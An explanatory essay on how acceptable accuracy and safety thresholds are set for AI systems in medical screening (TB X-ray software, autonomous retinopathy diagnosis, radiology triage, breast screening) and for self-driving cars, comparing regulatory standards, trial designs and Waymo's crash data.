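Software that reads chest X-rays gives each image a score, and a screening programme sends people who score above a chosen threshold for a diagnostic test. *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds* (Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues, 2025) reports on 52,835 people in Uganda screened with one such product, qXR. At the manufacturer's recommended threshold of 0.5, sensitivity was 79.1% and specificity 94.8%, which meets none of WHO's three minimum profiles for screening. At 0.1, the figures were 89.9% and 83.6%, just short of the profile for a single test. The study's counts suggest that a threshold of 0.9 would give about 63% and 98%, enough to meet the profile for hard-to-reach places. The same software can therefore meet one profile or none, depending on the threshold the user sets.

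These sensitivities depend on an assumption about people with scores below 0.1, who made up 83% of the total. Sung and colleagues didn't test them and assumed that one in 1,000 had TB. If the true figure were three in 1,000, sensitivity at the 0.1 threshold would be 74.5% instead of 89.9%.

A threshold that works in Uganda may not work elsewhere. WHO calls it "essential" to calibrate the threshold for each setting and population, because the same software at the same threshold has performed very differently in different places. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond overall accuracy*, review the reasons:

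- Old disease leaves scars that look like new disease. In South Africa, qXR's specificity at 0.5 was 87.3% for people who had never had TB and 37.3% for people who had.
- Scores from different products don't mean the same thing. At a score of 0.5, the sensitivity of 12 products ranged from under 50% to 89.1%.
- Updates can shift the scores. After an update to a product called Lunit, keeping the old threshold would have cut specificity from 45.8% to 23.1%.

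The right threshold also depends on how many diagnostic tests a programme can afford. Sung and colleagues worked out thresholds for a programme willing to do 50 tests to find one case, which means testing anyone with at least a 2% chance of having TB. That chance corresponded to a score of 0.47 for men under 40 but 0.89 for women aged 40 and over, because women had less TB and older people had more lung abnormalities from other causes. Using separate thresholds raised sensitivity by only about two percentage points at the same specificity, so a single local threshold may be good enough.

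Calibrating a threshold properly is expensive because people whom the software clears also need a diagnostic test. To show with 95% confidence that sensitivity is above 90%, a programme needs at least 29 people with TB, all of whom the software flags. Where 1% of people have TB, finding 29 means testing about 2,900. Many programmes can't afford this and will have to rely on data from a similar setting. EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025) reports that WHO approved the products in 2025 after an independent evaluation, but approval doesn't set the threshold for a particular clinic.

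### Diabetic eye disease: no specialist reads the image

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can cause blindness. IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, analyses photographs of a patient's eyes in a primary care clinic and decides whether the patient has more than mild disease. No doctor reads the photographs first. In 2018, IDx-DR became the first AI system the FDA authorised to make a diagnosis on its own.

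*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff et al., 2018) enrolled 900 people with diabetes who had no history of retinopathy. Experts at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded more detailed images of the same eyes, and their grades served as the right answers. The experts found more than mild disease in 198 people.

The trial's targets were a sensitivity above 85% and a specificity above 82.5%. IDx-DR achieved 87.2% and 90.7%, and 96.1% of participants had images it could analyse. The 95% confidence interval for specificity, 88.3% to 92.7%, is entirely above the target. The interval for sensitivity is 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true sensitivity could plausibly be below 85%. For that whole interval to be above 85% in a trial of this size, IDx-DR would have needed to find about 90% of the cases.

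IDx-DR works without a specialist, but patients who test positive are referred to one. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, a 2026 review, points out that the system identifies patients who need a referral and doesn't make the final diagnosis, although *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*, a paper from the same year discussed below, describes the clinician as out of the loop. In 1,000 patients like those in the trial, IDx-DR would refer about 71 people unnecessarily and miss about 30 of the 238 with disease. Unlike the false alarms, which the specialist soon corrects, the misses remain uncorrected until the next screening.

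The sensitivity and specificity targets are almost the same, although on this reasoning sensitivity should be well above specificity, as in WHO's screening profiles. A sensitivity of 85% is easier to defend for retinopathy than for TB, since retinopathy isn't infectious and usually worsens slowly enough for the next screening to catch it, but this doesn't hold for patients who don't come back. The manufacturer bears some of the cost of mistakes because it accepts contractual liability for the system's results in place of the clinician.

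Since 2018 researchers have tested similar systems on many more people. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* cites an evaluation of EyeArt, another system, in 30,405 consecutive screening episodes in England, where it caught 95.7% of the retinopathy that needed referral. It also cites a randomised trial in which an autonomous system raised screening completion among young people with diabetes to 100%. It warns, however, that removing the clinician also removes a continual source of feedback on the system's mistakes.

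Manufacturers have been closely involved in the newer trials. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a 2023 study, at eight American primary care sites, of a version of LumineticsCore for a cheaper handheld camera. The manufacturer funded the study, and the FDA advised on the endpoints and statistics. Employees of the company that makes a rival system, AEYE-DS, co-wrote *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026), which covers three trials of that system in more than 1,200 patients. Setting the endpoints in advance and having an outside reading centre grade the images both limit a company's influence on such results.

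### Urgent scans: changing only the order

Triage software in radiology checks scans for urgent problems, such as bleeding in the brain, and alerts a doctor to read those scans sooner. The FDA (2020) put such software in class II, the middle of its three risk classes, after authorising the first product in February 2018. Under the definition in FDA records republished by Innolitics, the software can't remove a scan from the queue or mark a spot on the image, and every scan still gets an ordinary reading by default.

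The FDA attaches requirements called special controls to radiological triage software. According to FindLaw's *Radiological computer aided triage and notification software*, manufacturers must test how effective the triage is, for example by measuring how much sooner doctors review urgent scans. They must also report the algorithm's accuracy with confidence intervals and break the results down by factors such as disease stage and imaging equipment. The rule sets no minimum sensitivity or specificity.

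A manufacturer can get clearance through the 510(k) route by showing that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The FDA reviewed CuraRad-ICH (FDA, 2020) and HALO (FDA, 2021) this way. Each new product therefore has to perform comparably to an earlier one, even when the rule sets no figure.

A simple example shows why a miss does less harm in triage. Suppose 105 scans are waiting, five of which show bleeding, and a radiologist reads one every five minutes in random order. On average, a scan with bleeding is 53rd in the queue. Now suppose software flags four of the five, along with ten scans that show no bleeding, and the radiologist reads those 14 first.

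| | Average place in the queue | Change in waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| Bleeding, no software | 53rd | – |
| Bleeding, flagged | between 7th and 8th | almost 4 hours less |
| Bleeding, missed | 60th | 35 minutes more |

A patient whose scan the software misses waits 35 minutes longer than they would without it, but the radiologist still reads the scan. Even if the software flagged only two of the five scans with bleeding, with the same ten false alarms, the average scan with bleeding would move from 53rd to 38th in the queue. Urgent scans are read sooner on average whenever the software flags a larger share of them than of harmless scans. That requirement would be far too weak if patients were sent home on the software's all-clear.

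The argument depends on radiologists reading the unflagged scans as carefully and almost as soon as before. If a hospital starts leaving unflagged scans until the morning, a scan the software misses at 10 p.m. could go unread all night. A radiologist who trusts the software may also look less closely at a scan it hasn't flagged. The limits in the FDA's definition keep the software's influence low in theory, but a hospital has to check its reading times and missed findings to know whether that is true in practice. Thirty-five minutes can also matter a great deal to someone with a brain bleed, so the average gain doesn't make misses harmless.

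### Breast screening: how much worse is tolerable?

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could replace some of that work. The software marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two of them read it. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for 105,915 women randomly assigned to AI-supported or standard reading.

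The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. The trial was designed to show non-inferiority, meaning that the new method isn't worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. The margin was 20%, so the whole 95% interval for the ratio of the new method's interval-cancer rate to the old one's had to be below 1.20.

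| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the AI-supported method passed. The trial doesn't show that AI reduces interval cancers, because that range includes 1, which would mean no difference. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, the method cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

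A trial with a wide margin can still be hard to pass when the outcome is rare, and the AI-supported method passed this one narrowly. By a standard approximation, 84 interval cancers in the AI group instead of 82 would have pushed the top of the confidence interval to about 1.21. If both groups had had 93, it would have reached about 1.33, and the AI-supported method would have failed despite doing exactly as well as two radiologists.

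The figures imply that AI-supported reading found about 76 more cancers at screening, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 65 would probably have turned up at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. Finding such cancers earlier raises sensitivity without necessarily helping anyone, which is a good reason to judge a screening method by its interval cancers.

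### Who should choose the margin?

Among 100,000 women, standard reading leaves about 176 interval cancers, and a 20% margin allows up to about 35 more. In exchange, radiologists do about 88,000 fewer of the 200,000 readings. If all 35 extra cancers occurred, the health service would save about 2,500 readings for each one.

Statisticians shouldn't be the only people to decide whether that trade is fair. Researchers and manufacturers benefit from a wide margin because it makes a trial smaller and a pass more likely. Health services save money and scarce staff time. The women bear the extra cancers, although they may also gain. Jessie Gommers, the trial's lead author, said in a news release from The Lancet that freeing radiologists for other work might shorten patients' waiting times (quoted in AJMC, 2026).

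WHO (2024) left much of the choice of figures to manufacturers in a draft specification for TB software that replaces a radiologist. Manufacturers must compare the software with at least three radiologists and justify a sample size based partly on the non-inferiority margin and the "acceptable difference" from human readers. Requiring a justification is better than nothing, but manufacturers still propose how much worse than human readers their own software may be.

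It would be better if the screening programme set the margin before the trial, together with women who attend screening, and statisticians then worked out the sample size. Chen and colleagues make a similar recommendation for TB, calling minimum acceptable performance a normative decision that should involve affected communities. Patients may well want a narrower margin than professionals. In the bowel-cancer survey described earlier, patients would accept more than three times as many false alarms as professionals to find one more cancer.

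Participants would also have to consider that a narrower margin requires a much larger trial. If the two methods were equally good, a trial would need about 260,000 women to have an even chance of meeting a 20% margin, and nearly a million to have the same chance of meeting a 10% margin. Participants might reasonably accept a 20% margin for the trial and ask for close monitoring afterwards.

Whoever chooses the margin should also fix the baseline by comparing every system with two radiologists. If each new system were instead compared with the last one and allowed 20% more interval cancers, three replacements in a row could raise interval cancers by 73% without any of them failing the test.

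### Do the figures follow from the costs of errors?

| Use | Requirement | Result | What happens after a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| TB screening with one test | at least 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity | 89.9% and 83.6% (qXR in Uganda, threshold 0.1) | the person goes home |
| Diabetic eye disease | above 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity | 87.2% and 90.7% (IDx-DR) | nobody checks until the next screening |
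| Urgent scans | effective triage, with no fixed accuracy | varies by product | a radiologist reads the scan later |
| Breast screening | interval cancers less than 20% above standard reading | 12% lower (from 35% lower to 18% higher) | at least one radiologist has read the mammogram |

The differences broadly reflect the consequences of errors. Sensitivity targets are fixed where a negative result means no further checks for the time being, but there is no fixed figure for the use in which a radiologist reads everything anyway. Breast screening AI is compared with existing practice instead of a fixed target because Sweden already has a good service that AI could make worse. Many places that need TB screening have no radiologist to compare the software with.

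The net-benefit calculation would also have allowed quite different targets, because the existing ones fit a wide range of views about how many false alarms are acceptable for each case found. At 1% prevalence, a test that just meets WHO's targets of 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity is worth using if finding one case justifies between 22 and 792 needless diagnostic tests. Among patients like those in the IDx-DR trial, a system that just meets that trial's targets is worth using if finding one case justifies between about 0.7 and 18 needless visits to a specialist.

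WHO's model explains some of its figures. When prevalence falls from 1% to 0.25%, a test needs a specificity of about 95% to keep the share of referred people who have TB near 5%, which matches WHO's optimal figure. But the model doesn't explain why the sensitivity figure rises from 90% to 95%, since a missed case does no more harm where TB is rare. Nor does it explain why WHO asks for 98% specificity from the test with 60% sensitivity, when about 89% would satisfy the 5% rule at 1% prevalence.

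Precedent probably explains some of the remaining difference. Well before the 2025 profiles, WHO's guideline group had compared X-ray software with human readers at a sensitivity of 90%, according to WHO's *3.2.1 Summary of the evidence and rationale*. The group's recommendation covered other brands only if they performed no worse than the three products it reviewed in 2020. The FDA's 510(k) route makes a similar comparison with earlier products a legal requirement. Relying on precedent gives developers a clear target, but a weak early product can keep the standard low for years.

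The figures also reflected what developers could achieve. For one kind of test, WHO lowered its goal from finding 60% of cases to finding 50%, because a test with the minimum sensitivity of 60% could not reach the higher goal. Kohli and colleagues say that the experts adjusted the diagnostic figures to be "aspirational yet realistic". That is sensible when the alternative is no test at all, but such figures go out of date as the technology improves. EyeArt's sensitivity of 95.7% can't be compared directly with IDx-DR's 87.2%, because it comes from a different population and a different definition of disease. But if a newer system did reach 95% on patients like those in the IDx-DR trial, with similar specificity and cost, a clinic would have little reason to keep accepting 85%.

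## How safe must a self-driving car be, and compared with whom?

In the Swedish trial, AI-supported screening had to do about as well as two radiologists. The natural baseline for a self-driving car is a human driver. But the average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, half asleep or looking at their phones, so a car could beat the average and still drive worse than most sober people.

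Regulators and safety engineers use four standards. A car may have to be safer than the average driver, match a careful and competent one, stay below a fixed rate of deaths, or carry as little risk as its maker can reasonably achieve.

### The average driver and the careful driver

The most lenient standard is a positive risk balance, which requires only that the cars do less harm overall than human drivers would. A German government ethics commission recommended it in 2017 as a condition for licensing automated cars.

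Whether a self-driving car prevents deaths can depend on which drivers it replaces. As a rough example, suppose that drunk, distracted and speeding drivers did 5% of the driving but accounted for 40% of the deaths. With the 2013 American average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the rate for everyone else would be 0.69, which is 37% lower. A car 10% safer than average, at 0.98, would prevent deaths if it replaced drivers of every kind, but if it replaced only careful drivers, deaths on those miles would rise by about 40%.

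The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is meant to prevent this. It requires the government to write safety principles that aim for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for safer roads overall. *Automated vehicles* (2026), the government's consultation on a draft of these principles, proposes a standard equivalent to such drivers and no higher.

Before the Act, the bodies that advise on law reform considered three options: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and safer than the average driver. Everyone who responded wanted the cars to be safer than human drivers in general, but they agreed on little else. When the government proposed the "competent and careful" standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it. Some critics thought it was too low for machines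 that never get tired. Companies replied that nobody has defined a higher standard or knows how to measure one. The government fears that going beyond international rules would delay cars that it expects to save lives.

"Careful and competent" has no precise definition either. The draft describes it through ten principles, mostly about behaviour, such as obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. Examiners can check behaviour before a car has driven many miles. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete definition for automated lane-keeping systems: a driver good enough to start training as a driving examiner.

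The government believes that if each car behaves like a careful and competent driver, the fleet will be as safe as such drivers. That is likely but not certain, because a list of good human habits mainly covers mistakes that humans make. A car could show every habit on the list and still make mistakes that humans rarely make, such as braking hard for a floating plastic bag.

The draft contains no numerical target. The government argues that British trials are too small to prove a crash rate, that local police data are sometimes unreliable, and that crash figures are available only after the cars are on the road. These are good reasons not to make a crash rate a condition of first approval, but weaker reasons for having no target later. The Act requires a yearly report on how the fleet is performing, and readers could compare that performance with a published target. The consultation closed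 on 9 September 2026, according to the law firm CMS.

A new United Nations regulation on automated driving uses almost the same standard, which is one reason the UK prefers it. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum approved the text on 24 June 2026. Manufacturers would need an audited safety management system, credible tests and continuous monitoring after sale. The United Nations (2026) formally notified the countries in the underlying treaty on 30 July, and the regulation will take effect around the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave an overly optimistic estimate of about a month.

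### A fixed rate, and "as low as reasonably practicable"

In a footnote to *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), the European Commission suggested 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in 10 million hours, as an indicative criterion for putting fully automated vehicles on the market. It took the figure from accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. Manufacturers may use another measure if they can show that their vehicles add no risk compared with human-driven ones in similar services and conditions. The figure is therefore one way to meet the binding requirement, which is a comparison with human driving.

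The fourth standard comes from British safety law, which often requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). A company must add a safeguard unless the cost is grossly out of proportion to the harm it would prevent. Suppose an extra sensor would cost £5 million across a fleet and prevent two deaths, and the government values preventing a death at £2 million. The cost exceeds the £4 million benefit, but not grossly, so the company should fit the sensor even if its cars are already much safer than human drivers.

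ALARP has rough outer limits too. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as normally intolerable for a member of the public, and a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

The table converts all these figures to common units, assuming an average speed of 30 miles an hour. The two ALARP limits also assume a passenger who spends an hour a day in the car. The British average assumes about 1,600 deaths a year over 330 billion vehicle miles.

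| Standard | Deaths per 100 million miles | Deaths per 10 million hours |
|---|---|---|
| Average US driver, 2013 | 1.09 | 3.3 |
| ALARP, limit of what is tolerable | 0.91 | 2.7 |
| Careful US driver (invented figures above) | 0.69 | 2.1 |
| Average driver in Great Britain | 0.48 | 1.5 |
| EU indicative rate | 0.33 | 1.0 |
| ALARP, broadly acceptable | 0.009 | 0.03 |

The ALARP rows cover only the risk to one passenger, while the others count everybody killed, including pedestrians. But "better than the average driver" still means different things in different countries. A car twice as safe as the average American driver, at 0.55, would be slightly worse than the average British one. To address this, the UK draft requires any comparison with human drivers to use data from similar places, and from British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding.

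Whether the death rate is measured per hour or per mile also matters. The EU's hourly rate allows 0.17 deaths per 100 million miles at 60 miles an hour and 0.67 at 15. A shuttle bus travelling at the lower speed could therefore kill four times as many people per mile as a car on the motorway and still meet the EU rate.

The EU rules also include tests for particular situations, some of which require more than a human could do. If another vehicle cuts in and the automated car is closing on it at 60 km/h, the automated car must avoid a crash whenever it has at least 1.64 seconds before impact. The calculation assumes that the car starts to brake after 0.1 seconds and takes another 0.3 seconds to reach full braking. The same regulation assumes that human drivers in other traffic take 1.5 seconds to react, which means they would need about 3 seconds to avoid the same crash.

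### Is it wrong to wait for a better car?

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND made the best-known case for allowing self-driving cars early, in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They compared allowing the cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Since nobody knows how fast the cars will spread or improve, they modelled road deaths in hundreds of possible futures. Over the long term, waiting did not save lives in any of these futures, and in some it led to more than half a million extra deaths.

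A simplified example illustrates the result. Suppose a country has 40,000 road deaths a year and automated cars do a tenth of the driving. Cars that are 10% safer than average would save 400 lives a year, and cars that are 75% safer would save 3,000. If the safer cars are ten years away, releasing the 10% safer cars now saves 4,000 lives over those ten years. If experience on the road also makes the 75% safer cars available three years sooner, the total over the same period rises to 11,800.

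Most of that total depends on the cars improving faster because they are in use. This is plausible, since rare situations appear only over many miles. But developers can also learn from simulation and from test cars with a human ready to take over, so the benefit of early release may be smaller than the model implies.

One objection is that automated cars make new kinds of error. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The car struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over, which few human drivers would have done. Cars with the same software also share its faults, so one bad update could cause crashes across a whole fleet on the same day, even if the fleet's average crash rate has been low so far.

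The benefits may also be uneven. If self-driving cars cut deaths among their occupants from 80 to 40 but raised pedestrian deaths from 20 to 35, total deaths would fall by a quarter. The cars would meet the standard of a positive risk balance, even though pedestrians would be far worse off. One of the UK's draft principles is therefore that developers should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk" to any group of road users, which is a sensible addition to that standard.

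Early release could lose more lives than it saves if it damages public trust. In the example, it saved 4,000 lives over ten years. If a public backlash then kept all automated cars off the road for two years, when the better cars would have saved 3,000 lives a year, 6,000 lives would be lost. Something like this happened to Cruise on a small scale. California suspended its permits after the 2023 crash, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business the following year. Waymo, its main competitor, kept expanding, so one company's failure doesn't necessarily end the whole technology.

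Kalra and Groves are right that delaying self-driving cars also harms people, even if nobody can name them. Their argument is strongest for a car that is clearly safer than the drivers it replaces and that a regulator can quickly take off the road. It is weak for a car measured at 10% safer than the average driver, because a slightly different baseline could erase that margin.

### How much safer do people want the cars to be?

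Surveys suggest that most people want far more than 10%. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019), Peng Liu and colleagues asked 499 people in China whether various levels of traffic risk were acceptable, either for self-driving vehicles or for human-driven ones. They fitted a curve for each type of vehicle, relating risk to the share of people who accepted it, and compared the risk levels accepted by equal shares of each group.

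To be tolerable, self-driving vehicles had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. For half of the respondents to find them broadly acceptable, their risk had to be about a hundred times lower than the current traffic risk. Given the American death rate, the first level is 0.22 to 0.27 deaths per 100 million miles and the second is about 0.01. The first is somewhat stricter than the EU's indicative rate, and the second is close to what British regulators call broadly acceptable.

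Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan (2021) found two causes of such demands in three preregistered studies with 4,566 participants. People distrust algorithms even when the algorithms do well, and most people think they drive better than average. Someone who believes they are twice as safe as the average driver will see a car that is 40% safer than average as a step down. Both biases were hard to shift, and the researchers suggested that advocates of self-driving cars may put too much emphasis on safety.

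Regulators shouldn't simply adopt these figures as acceptance thresholds. People find it hard to judge tiny probabilities on a questionnaire, as the surveys about cancer testing showed. A hundredfold improvement could also take decades. And people who overestimate their own driving are making a factual mistake, which better information might correct. In public workshops for the UK government, people were more willing to accept the "careful and competent" standard once they understood that it was above the level of the average driver.

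Part of the demand may be reasonable, though. Drivers accept a risk they partly control, while pedestrians never agreed to share the street with a company's software. Wanting a larger safety margin for a risk somebody else imposes isn't a bias, and a regulator could provide that margin by requiring, say, half the average driver's crash rate instead of nine-tenths.

### Waymo's twelve criteria

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in more than ten American cities, has published an unusually full account of how it approves new software. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), whose nine authors all work for the company, lists twelve approval criteria.

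| Criterion | What Waymo assesses |
|---|---|
| System safety | hazards from faults, design gaps and foreseeable misuse |
| Cybersecurity | how feasible an attack is and how much harm it could do |
| Verification and validation | whether the system passes the tests for each requirement |
| Collision avoidance | responses to dangerous moves by other road users |
| Predicted collision risk | expected crash rates compared with human drivers |
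| Impeded progress | improper stops, breakdowns in traffic and slow driving |
| Rules of the road | compliance with traffic law |
| Vulnerable road users | behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooters and motorcycles |
| High severity | situations that could badly injure someone |
| Conservative severity estimates | the worst plausible result of each software bug |
| Risk management | risks that remain above "very low" after safeguards |
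| Field safety | monitoring of the cars in service |

For collision avoidance, engineers recreate conflicts that another road user starts, such as a driver running a red light. They compare the software with a reference driver, for example a model of an unimpaired person who always watches the danger. Such a driver is much closer to "careful and competent" than to average. Each scenario counts for or against the software, depending on whether the software crashes less or more than the reference driver and how severe the injuries would be. Waymo then grades the software on groups of scenarios, each with its own minimum score.

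Grading by group can hide a problem. Suppose the software avoids 20 crashes that the model driver would have had, but causes 8 that the model driver would have avoided. The group's score is positive, but the 8 crashes might share a single cause, such as failing to see motorcycles at dusk. Waymo could still notice the problem through its other criteria, including the one for vulnerable road users.

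Predicted collision risk is an estimate of crashes per million miles at each level of severity. It combines crashes and near misses from testing and earlier service with simulations of how those events could have turned out. Waymo compares the estimate with an adjusted human benchmark. It also considers how certain the difference is, whether the new release is worse than the last one, and how the car behaves in particular kinds of encounter. A release's predicted risk could therefore be well below the human benchmark and still raise concern because the release is worse than the software it would replace.

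The criterion for impeded progress is needed because a car that stops whenever it is unsure would rarely hit anything, just as a detector that flags every patient misses no cancers. Waymo sets target rates for improper stops near fast roads, delays to other vehicles, and cars that staff have to recover, and it estimates how many crashes the stops might cause. The target rates depend on the planned scale of deployment, which makes sense because fifty cars stranded at once can block an ambulance, while a single one is a nuisance. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stopped at unlit traffic lights and added to the congestion.

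The high-severity assessment covers situations too rare to show up reliably in a crash rate. Engineers check whether their tests cover the dangerous situations they can foresee, how the software performs in them, and how often they still discover new ones. If they found 40 new types in the first million miles and 2 in the tenth million, the list would probably be nearly complete for those roads, but it would be less useful for a city with snow.

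### Who decides, and on what terms?

Waymo decides whether to release new software by weighing several criteria together in a qualitative judgement. The company says it can't yet combine such different risks into one number. Specialists responsible for each method report their results and recommend targets, a committee of senior managers makes a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides. No criterion formally outranks the others, but Waymo has blocked a release because of a single event.

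Waymo sets its targets before each evaluation, but Favarò and colleagues left them out of the paper, arguing that industry and regulators should first agree on what to measure. Outsiders therefore can't tell how demanding the targets are, or whether the board has ever approved a release that missed one. Weighing many kinds of evidence together has advantages, but it also makes it easier for a company under commercial pressure to excuse a bad result. Waymo could reduce this concern by showing its targets to a regulator and recording its reasons whenever it approves a release that misses one.

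When the board approves a release, it also sets the terms of the rollout. It decides which parts of the operational design domain (the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the car is designed to drive) to include. It might leave out dense fog, for example. It also decides how quickly the software reaches the fleet, the maximum number of miles, and how those miles are divided between cities.

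Limiting miles is a simple way to contain a poorly measured risk. If serious crashes could plausibly be as frequent as 0.2 per million miles, a cap of 2 million miles keeps the expected number at or below 0.4. Waymo can then raise the cap as its estimate improves.

### How safe are Waymo's cars so far?

Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same cities. Its latest figures cover 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.

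| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |

The first row means about 3 serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. With so few crashes, the long-run average could plausibly be as high as 9 over the same distance, which would still be 84% lower than for human drivers. Injury crashes were 93% lower for pedestrians, 86% lower for cyclists and 82% lower for motorcyclists, so there is no sign that the cars protect passengers by putting those groups at greater risk. The first row combines deaths with serious injuries, so it doesn't give a death rate to compare with the EU's figure. At the 2013 American rate, human drivers would have had only about three deaths over this distance,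 too few for a useful comparison.

In September 2026, Waymo called the data "unequivocal" and said that at least 841 people had avoided injury. That is too strong, because 841 is the difference between Waymo's injury crashes and an estimate of how many human drivers would have had. The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- Americans don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raised the human rate to allow for this.
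- The benchmark is the average driver, including drunk and distracted ones.
- Driverless taxis often travel empty, so a crash has fewer people to injure.

Crashes involving automated cars appear less severe than those involving human-driven cars partly because many automated cars are empty. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, analysed reports from all American operators and found that 52% of driverless crashes involved a car with no passengers. Among the more severe crashes between 2021 and 2024, someone was hurt in 44% of those with passengers in the automated car and 14% of those without, compared with 66% for human-driven vehicles. Empty cars accounted for about 42% of the apparent gap in severity.

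A deliberately pessimistic calculation shows how far these assumptions could reduce the 82%. It applies each change on top of the last, assumes that careful drivers are 37% safer (an invented figure), and uses Jang's injury rates for cars with passengers.

| Injury crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Waymo | Waymo lower by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's own comparison | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% |
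| No allowance for unreported crashes | 2.56 | 0.67 | 74% |
| Careful drivers only | 1.62 | 0.67 | 59% |
| Passengers in every Waymo | 1.62 | 1.04 | 36% |

The first change understates Waymo's advantage because many human crashes do go unreported. The true advantage is probably well above 36%. On these roads, Waymo's cars very likely achieve a positive risk balance and may well be as safe as careful drivers.

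An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation, supports the main result. For *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS researchers read the crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers in independent safety study* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

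That 68% depends partly on judgement about which crashes count as reportable. Jang used a language model to apply a similar rule and counted 26.8% of crashes as possibly reportable, where the institute counted 21.6%. If the count of Waymo's driverless crashes rose in the same proportion, its advantage would fall to about 61%.

Results also differed by city. The institute found crash rates 76% lower than for human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, where Waymo's own comparison shows 90% fewer injury crashes. The two studies count different crashes over different years, and Waymo adjusts its benchmark for the busier streets where its cars spend more time. In Austin the institute found a rate 4% higher than for human drivers, but Collision Repair Mag notes that this figure is based on about 555,000 miles. At the average human rate, drivers would have only two or three crashes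 over that distance.

Some of the remaining crashes are hard for the software to prevent. Rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48% in Waymo's data. Jang found that, across all companies, automated cars hit the vehicle in front only about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit from behind. For human drivers the numbers are equal. Sudden braking could in principle cause some of these crashes, although Jang found no sign of this in how the cars were moving at impact.

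The record also leaves out freeways. Human drivers have 22% of their police-reported crashes there, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and Waymo is now preparing to drive on freeways in more cities. The record covers only one company because others don't publish how many driverless miles they drive. Without that figure, nobody outside those companies can calculate their crash rates, so a regulator would have to make them report it before applying any of the four standards.

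### Why aviation demands one in a billion

Aviation regulators start from the possible failures of an aircraft's systems and grade each one by its consequences. European and American rules for large aircraft set roughly these limits:

| Consequence of the failure | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Major: a significant loss of safety margin, perhaps some injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
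| Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

The last level, which the rules call "extremely improbable", came from a rough calculation. Historically, airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of these, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators wanted new aircraft to do no worse. They assumed an aircraft has about a hundred possible catastrophic failures and divided the system-failure rate equally among them, which gave one per billion hours for each.

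The total of one in 10 million per hour happens to match the number in the EU's footnote on cars, but the car figure counts individual deaths from any cause. The aviation figure counts only accidents caused by system failures, and each accident could kill hundreds of people.

Testing can't demonstrate a rate this low, so engineers calculate it from the failure rates of parts and the number of backups. The design must also ensure that no single failure, however unlikely, can be catastrophic. For software, engineers follow a development process that gets stricter as the consequences of a failure get worse, rather than calculating a probability of error.

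This method only partly suits cars. Waymo's system-safety criterion resembles it, since brakes and computers fail in ways that engineers can list. But many crashes happen when everything is working and the car wrongly predicts what a cyclist will do. Nobody can list all such errors in advance and give each a probability, so comparisons with human drivers matter more for cars. Cars do have the advantage that they can usually stop when something goes wrong.

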